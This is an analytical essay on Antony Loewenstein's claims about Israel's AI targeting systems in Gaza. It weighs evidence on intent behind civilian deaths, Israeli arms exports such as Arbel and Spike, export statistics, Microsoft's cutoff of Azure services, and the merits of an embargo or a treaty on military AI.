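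Loewenstein introduced his Haaretz interview about *NAZA* on his website by describing the film's subject as Israel's "indiscriminate targeting and killing". He said that the "hysterical" reaction in Israel came mostly from people who had not seen the film. "Indiscriminate" is an odd word for what the directors describe, because it means failing to distinguish between fighters and civilians, and the officers in *NAZA* counted the civilians house by house before approving the strike.

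He offered a more consistent version in the June 2026 podcast. According to the episode notes from Computer Says Maybe, he argued that precision warfare is "just performative" for Israel, which has the means to kill precisely but finds this at odds with the logic of genocide. Barrows-Friedman's *Day 187* had introduced Loewenstein's April 2024 appearance on The Electronic Intifada with a similar idea, that Israel uses AI to justify indiscriminate bombing. On this view, commanders mainly use the software to justify strikes they already want to carry out. Loewenstein also told Hedges that his sources in Israel had described the aim as mass destruction rather than pinpoint targeting. He did not name them. Destroying a district is not always the same aim as killing its residents, although bombing occupied homes does both.

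That commanders expected civilians to die does not by itself establish any of this. A commander can foresee deaths, and even accept far too many, without wanting them. One way to tell is to ask whether he would have been satisfied if the militant had died and the family had survived.

The reported allowances suggest that civilian deaths were not the goal for many Israeli commanders. If they were, the army would have had little reason to permit 20 for a junior militant and more than 100 for a brigade commander. The difference looks like a trade, however brutal, between civilian lives and military value. The army also reportedly had a practical reason to bomb homes, because marked men were easiest to find there. Strikes on houses that the target had left could have resulted from bad tracking or from a wish to kill the family.

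But the directors say soldiers knew that many of the approvals had no connection to targets of significant military value. If so, the trade was often a pretence. The "power targets", which were meant to affect civilians, are another reason for doubt. They suggest an intention to frighten people and destroy their buildings, and make an intention to kill them more plausible, though they don't prove it.

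There is strong evidence that the military foresaw and accepted large numbers of civilian deaths. The evidence that these deaths were the aim of the targeting system as a whole is weaker, though far from negligible. The distinction matters in law because an attack can be a war crime if the commander knows it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, whether or not he wants that harm, while genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. The military says that such an intent "never existed". People who accuse Israel of genocide also rely on evidence from outside the targeting system, such as the blockade and Israeli leaders' statements.

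Longer reviews and better data could save people whom the software had wrongly marked. But they would do little to protect the family of a correctly identified fighter unless commanders also lowered the casualty limits or stopped bombing homes. If Loewenstein is right that mass killing was the aim, better review of the software would not have prevented it, because officers who wanted to bomb those houses could have found another reason.

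## What does he say is being exported, and what has been shown?

Loewenstein made his broadest prediction about AI in January 2025, in the Middle East Eye article *Israel’s use of AI in Gaza is a terrifying model*. He wrote that, according to his sources, many nations look at Israel's use of AI in Gaza "with admiration and jealousy", but he didn't name the sources or the nations. He told readers to expect AI backed by Google, Microsoft and Amazon in other war zones soon. He also imagined governments using such tools at home to find critics and dissidents, a different task from choosing bombing targets.

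A foreign government could take four things from Israel's war: the targeting software, other weapons that Israeli forces used in Gaza, the kind of cloud and AI services that American companies sold to Israel, and the example of a state that went unpunished. There is strong evidence that the other weapons are being exported, and almost none that the targeting software is.

### Has anyone bought Gospel or Lavender?

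Nobody appears to have documented a sale of either system to another country. Loewenstein predicts that other countries will want them, but he has not named a buyer. Al-Shabaka (2024), a Palestinian policy network, went further when it advertised a discussion between him and the digital rights advocate Marwa Fatafta, listing "AI targeting systems" among the tools that Israel now exports. The wording was the organisers', and they gave examples for spyware, guns and drones but none for targeting systems.

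A secret sale is possible, and advice or training would leave little trace. But Lavender would be an awkward product to sell, because a buyer would need people to label examples and years of surveillance data on its own population. An Israeli adviser could sell the method more easily than the finished system.

Loewenstein cites a visit by foreign officers in November 2025 as evidence of interest in Israeli methods. The IDF (2025) described a five-day seminar for more than 100 senior representatives from 19 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, India, Japan and Morocco. They watched tanks, infantry, helicopters and drones train together, saw robots built for tunnels, and toured simulators where intelligence and artillery staff practise as a team. The IDF's article does not mention target-generating software, but it may be incomplete, since The Jerusalem Post refers to classified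 briefings. An Israeli officer told the newspaper that many of the visitors had fought in Afghanistan and Iraq and said they would learn from Gaza for urban warfare. Foreign armies clearly came to study the war, but it is not known whether they studied Lavender.

They could also get AI targeting elsewhere. The United States has its own system, Maven, and American companies supply much of the computing behind such systems. In a 2026 discussion of the spread of AI targeting between Lawfare, an American national security site, and the scholar Steve Feldstein, one question was whether the United Arab Emirates would be next. If it is, the seller might well be American, so the spread of AI targeting alone would not show that Israel had exported it.

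### Gaza at the arms fairs

Loewenstein told Hedges that Israeli companies now brazenly show videos at arms fairs of their weapons being used in Gaza. This happened at least once, at a Tel Aviv event in December 2025, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel uses video from Gaza genocide to market arms*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The video showed two attack drones flying into a building in Gaza and smoke rising from it. British embassy staff attended the event, three months after Britain kept Israeli officials out of its own arms fair.

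Sellers were more guarded at the Singapore Airshow in February 2024. Reuters found eleven Israeli contractors there, but the three largest and Israel's defence ministry declined to discuss the war or how their weapons had performed in it. An Elbit vice president said "We don't discuss weapons" at the unveiling of a drone. By the 2026 show, the ministry was openly advertising "operationally proven" technologies in *Air Defense Systems, Autonomous UAVs, and Counter-Drone Solutions* (2026).

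The French government tried to obstruct Israeli exhibitors at arms fairs in Paris. DW reported that black walls went up around Israeli stands at the June 2025 air show. Amir Baram, director general of Israel's Ministry of Defense, replied that Israeli industry "proves them in practice", according to the ministry's *Israel MOD Statement Regarding Israeli Participation in the Paris Air Show*. His example was the killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist, not anything in Gaza. A year later, France barred Israeli officials and a national pavilion from the Eurosatory arms fair. The ministry's *Packed Booths and Dozens of International Delegations* (2026) still reported dozens of official delegations at the companies' booths.

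The ministry denies that it uses battlefields as testing grounds, according to *Demand soars for Israel’s battle-tested weapons tech despite global criticism* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Arab News. That denial is hard to reconcile with what some companies say. In The Washington Post's *Israeli military tech start ups cash in on two years of war* (2026), the president of Kela, a start-up, describes "iteration under fire". Kela's staff prepared prototype drones controlled through optical fibre, which quickly went to troops at the front and were also used in sales pitches to foreign militaries that wanted battle-tested equipment. This is the process Loewenstein describes, but there is no comparable public evidence of it for Lavender.

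### The Indian-Israeli gun system

The AI weapon with the clearest export record is Arbel, a computerised firing system for rifles and machine guns. Middle East Eye's *Israel using AI weapons system co-produced with Indian firm* reported in November 2024 that Israeli troops were using it in Gaza. The soldier keeps the trigger pressed while a chip in the weapon makes the shots more accurate. Arbel is much more limited than Lavender because it does not tell soldiers whom to shoot.

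Israel Weapon Industries (IWI) and the Indian company Adani unveiled Arbel together in Gujarat in October 2022, a year before the war. IWI did not mention Adani when it promoted Arbel in 2024. The reporters could not establish which company had made what, and the analysts they consulted did not know how widely soldiers had used Arbel in Gaza.

Loewenstein told them he worried that Indian soldiers would use Arbel inside India and that other governments would buy it. The first had not happened by December 2025, when IWI's chief executive said the company was only in its "first conversations" about supplying Indian forces, according to ANI's *India in Talks with Israel for World’s First Computerised Rifle System* (2025). But in May 2026 another IWI executive, Semion Dukhan, told the Associated Press that more than two dozen countries were using Arbel. That figure comes from the company selling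 it, and Dukhan named no buyers. If the figure is roughly right, Arbel fits the laboratory thesis far better than Gospel does, though Gaza may not be why those countries bought it. IWI demonstrated Arbel to the reporters as a way to shoot down drones, which worry almost every army.

Loewenstein also said that India accounted for 40 to 45 percent of Israel's arms sales in official statistics, and guessed that the real share was higher. The ministry's contract figures contradict this for 2022 and 2024, when the whole Asia-Pacific region accounted for 30 and 23 percent. He may have been using a count of deliveries over several years. Amnesty International's *India* (2026) also identified at least 2,596 shipments of arms, parts and ammunition from India to Israel between October 2023 and November 2025.

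### Where the growth in exports came from

Israeli companies signed defense export contracts worth $12.5 billion in 2022, $13.1 billion in 2023, $14.8 billion in 2024 and a record $19.2 billion in 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026). In Middle East Eye's *Israel's arms industry thrives on genocide and the world keeps buying*, Loewenstein predicted higher sales in 2025 because of demand for the arms, drones, surveillance and AI tools that Israel had used in Gaza. He was right that sales would rise, but the products sold fit his explanation less well.

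The ministry publishes each product's share of the total, in Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023) for 2022, Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025) for 2024 and Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026) for 2025. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives rough values in billions of dollars:

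| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 12.5 | 14.8 | 19.2 |
| Missiles, rockets and air defence | 2.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Observation equipment and optronics | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Drones | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Command and communications | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Intelligence, information and cyber | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Contracts with Europe (all products) | 3.6 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Between 2022 and 2024, contracts for missiles, rockets and air defence grew by about $4.7 billion while the total grew by $2.2 billion, so combined sales of everything else fell. Europe's purchases grew by about $4.4 billion. In 2025 the missile category shrank and optronics (cameras, sights and other sensors) became the main source of growth. Over the whole period, missiles and air defence accounted for a little under half of the growth, and optronics for most of the rest.

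Much of the missile money came from Germany. In September 2023, before the Gaza war, Germany signed a deal worth about €4 billion for Arrow 3, a system that intercepts long-range missiles. The Israel Ministry of Defense (2026) attributes part of the 2025 record to an expansion of that deal. Governments buy Arrow 3 to defend against other states' missiles, and they learn nothing from it about controlling an occupied population. However, the missile category also includes missiles for attack, which the ministry does not separate from air defence.

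Targeting software would most likely come under command and communications or under intelligence and cyber. Together, these categories rose from about $1.5 billion in 2022 to $1.7 billion in 2025, which accounted for roughly 3 percent of the total growth. They don't cover all military AI, because some is built into sensors, missiles and drones. The jump in optronics could include surveillance equipment of the kind that worries Loewenstein, or it could be mostly gun sights. Drones, which he often mentions, fell from a quarter of contracts in 2022 to 1 percent in 2024. A few very large orders can change these shares substantially, since deals of at least $100 million made up more than half of the 2025 total.

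Ministry officials credit the performance of Israeli weapons in combat for the growth in sales, but they also mention larger foreign defence budgets and looser Israeli export rules. +972 Magazine's *Israel's arms sales are surging* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to European rearmament, noting that Elbit's share price rose sharply when the European Union announced new military spending and hardly followed events in Gaza. Share prices are a crude guide to why governments buy, but Loewenstein himself accepts that Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed European countries towards Israeli weapons, which explains more of the growth than AI does.

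### Did Spain come back?

Spain is an early test of Loewenstein's fear that countries would quietly return to Israeli suppliers. He quoted an Israeli defence source in Middle East Eye's *Gaza genocide* in October 2025 who had told the financial newspaper Calcalist that Spain would "come back on all fours" after the war. Loewenstein himself said only that Western countries would "perhaps" return, though he doubted that the cancellations would bring down the industry.

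Spain cancelled a €285 million order for Spike anti-tank missiles from the Israeli company Rafael in June 2025. +972 Magazine reported that by the following February, Spain was going to buy the missiles from EuroSpike, a German-Israeli joint venture in which Rafael owns 20 percent. Croatia and Serbia also announced that they would stop buying Israeli arms, but both kept buying Spike missiles.

So Loewenstein's pessimism looks justified for this contract, which was worth about a third of the total Spain is said to have cancelled. But the episode is weak evidence for the rest of his thesis. Spain needed an anti-tank missile, and nothing suggests that it admired Israel's conduct in Gaza or wanted its targeting software. The full effect of the cancellations may also come later. Another Israeli executive told Calcalist that because contracts take years to finalise, continued isolation would reduce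 exports in 2026 and have its full effect in 2027.

### Do technology companies see a downside?

In the December 2025 debate with Machold, Loewenstein said that most of the big technology companies working with Israel "see no downside to what they've done. Zero." But ten weeks earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), had told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

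The Guardian had reported in August that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this. The company reviewed its own business records, not the customer's files, and found evidence for parts of the report. Smith gave both a moral reason and a commercial one, saying that protecting privacy has business value because customers need to trust the service. So "zero" is wrong about Microsoft, though "most" may still be right.

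Microsoft's decision was also narrow. Smith wrote about surveillance and did not mention bombing, Gospel or Lavender, and the company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. According to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer it to Amazon. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments to customers. A cloud company in that position may need leaks to enforce its own rules.

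Israel imports these services rather than exporting them. Loewenstein's theory is that the companies used Gaza to impress larger customers. In his January 2025 essay he cited the Washington Post's finding that Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel after 7 October because it feared losing the business to Amazon. This shows that the companies competed for Israel's business, but he named no later contract that any of them won because of Gaza. He gave Hedges the example of Skydio, an American company whose drones Israel used in Gaza and American police now fly over many cities. But he conceded that the drones existed before the war, and he did not show that their use in Gaza persuaded any police force to buy them.

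In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Loewenstein told Athanasiadis (2026), in *The AI Struggle for Middle Earth in the U.S.-Israel War on Iran*, that without those centres Israel and the United States "are pretty blind". He may have been guessing. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, public reporting does not make clear whether any army in the war was using the centres that Iran hit. But the strikes do count against the claim of "zero" downside, because a cloud company that works for armies now has reason to fear attacks on its buildings.

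Loewenstein thinks some of these companies have motives besides money. In a 2026 interview with the Spanish newspaper El Periódico, excerpted on his website, he said that Palantir, an American data analysis company that works for militaries, has a "techno-fascist vision" and sees Western supremacy as the only possible path. If he is right about its beliefs, Palantir would be less likely than Microsoft to back away under criticism. Those beliefs still would not show what its software did in Gaza or whether the war won it new customers.

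### Is impunity a selling point?

Loewenstein relies on both public statements and private conversations for the claim that Israel sells the example of getting away with it. He said in the Jewish Currents debate that many countries talk openly about how much they admire Israel for getting away with the occupation, and that his book documents this. The book came out before the war, so it can't show what they thought of Israel's later conduct in Gaza. He told Hedges that he hears privately of admiration even from countries that oppose the war in public, particularly among Arab elites. Outsiders can't check the private remarks, but the sales figures provide a rough test. He said Arab countries were the second-largest group of buyers in 2024. In the ministry's figures, the Arab states that had normalised relations with Israel came third, with 12 percent, behind Europe and Asia-Pacific. Their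 purchases fell from roughly $3 billion in 2022 to about $1.8 billion in 2024. If Israel's conduct in Gaza impressed their rulers, it did not immediately lead them to spend more than before the war.

Other buyers tried not to be noticed. Dukhan said that IWI's customers included countries that had publicly promised not to deal with Israel. In February 2026, Israel's largest arms exhibition since the start of the war was held in a hall for 450 people, while the country's main fair in 2022 had drawn 12,000 visitors. Elbit and Rafael had no displays. +972 Magazine concluded that the trade had moved out of public view. Governments that hide their purchases seem to find the link to Gaza embarrassing. They may privately admire Israel's impunity, but they evidently think their own voters could punish them for buying.

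### An embargo or a treaty?

Loewenstein wants governments to stop buying weapons from Israel or selling weapons to it, and he thinks this will take a sustained movement to isolate the country economically. He told Hedges that Spain's cancellations show such pressure is possible. Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who appeared with him in Sydney, wants international rules on military AI.

A ban on buying would reduce the income from products like Arbel and Spike, but it would not stop the Israeli military from using Gospel and Lavender, which don't depend on any known foreign sales. It would also miss joint ventures like EuroSpike unless it covered Israeli designs made outside Israel. Air defence would probably be the hardest trade to end, because European governments would have to find other interceptors while they fear Russia.

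A ban on selling to Israel would affect the bombing more directly. If Machold is right that Israel depends on Western arms, the air force would soon have fewer bombs to drop, however many targets Gospel produced. To affect the software too, the ban would have to cover cloud services, and the large providers would have to act together. Otherwise the military could move its data from one to another.

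Walsh's approach could cover armies that an embargo on Israel would not, including those that buy AI targeting from American companies. Rules could require armies to measure error rates, keep records and give analysts enough time to reject a target. A rule that only required a human to approve each strike would change little, since Israel says it already does this. Israel could also refuse to sign, and rules about AI would not limit unguided bombs or the number of civilian deaths a commander may accept.

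The existing laws of war cover those decisions, but someone has to enforce them. Loewenstein told Middle East Eye in 2024 that AI weapons would keep spreading until the mass killing of civilians had legal consequences. Prosecutors could charge the commanders who set the casualty limits, whether or not software generated the targets.
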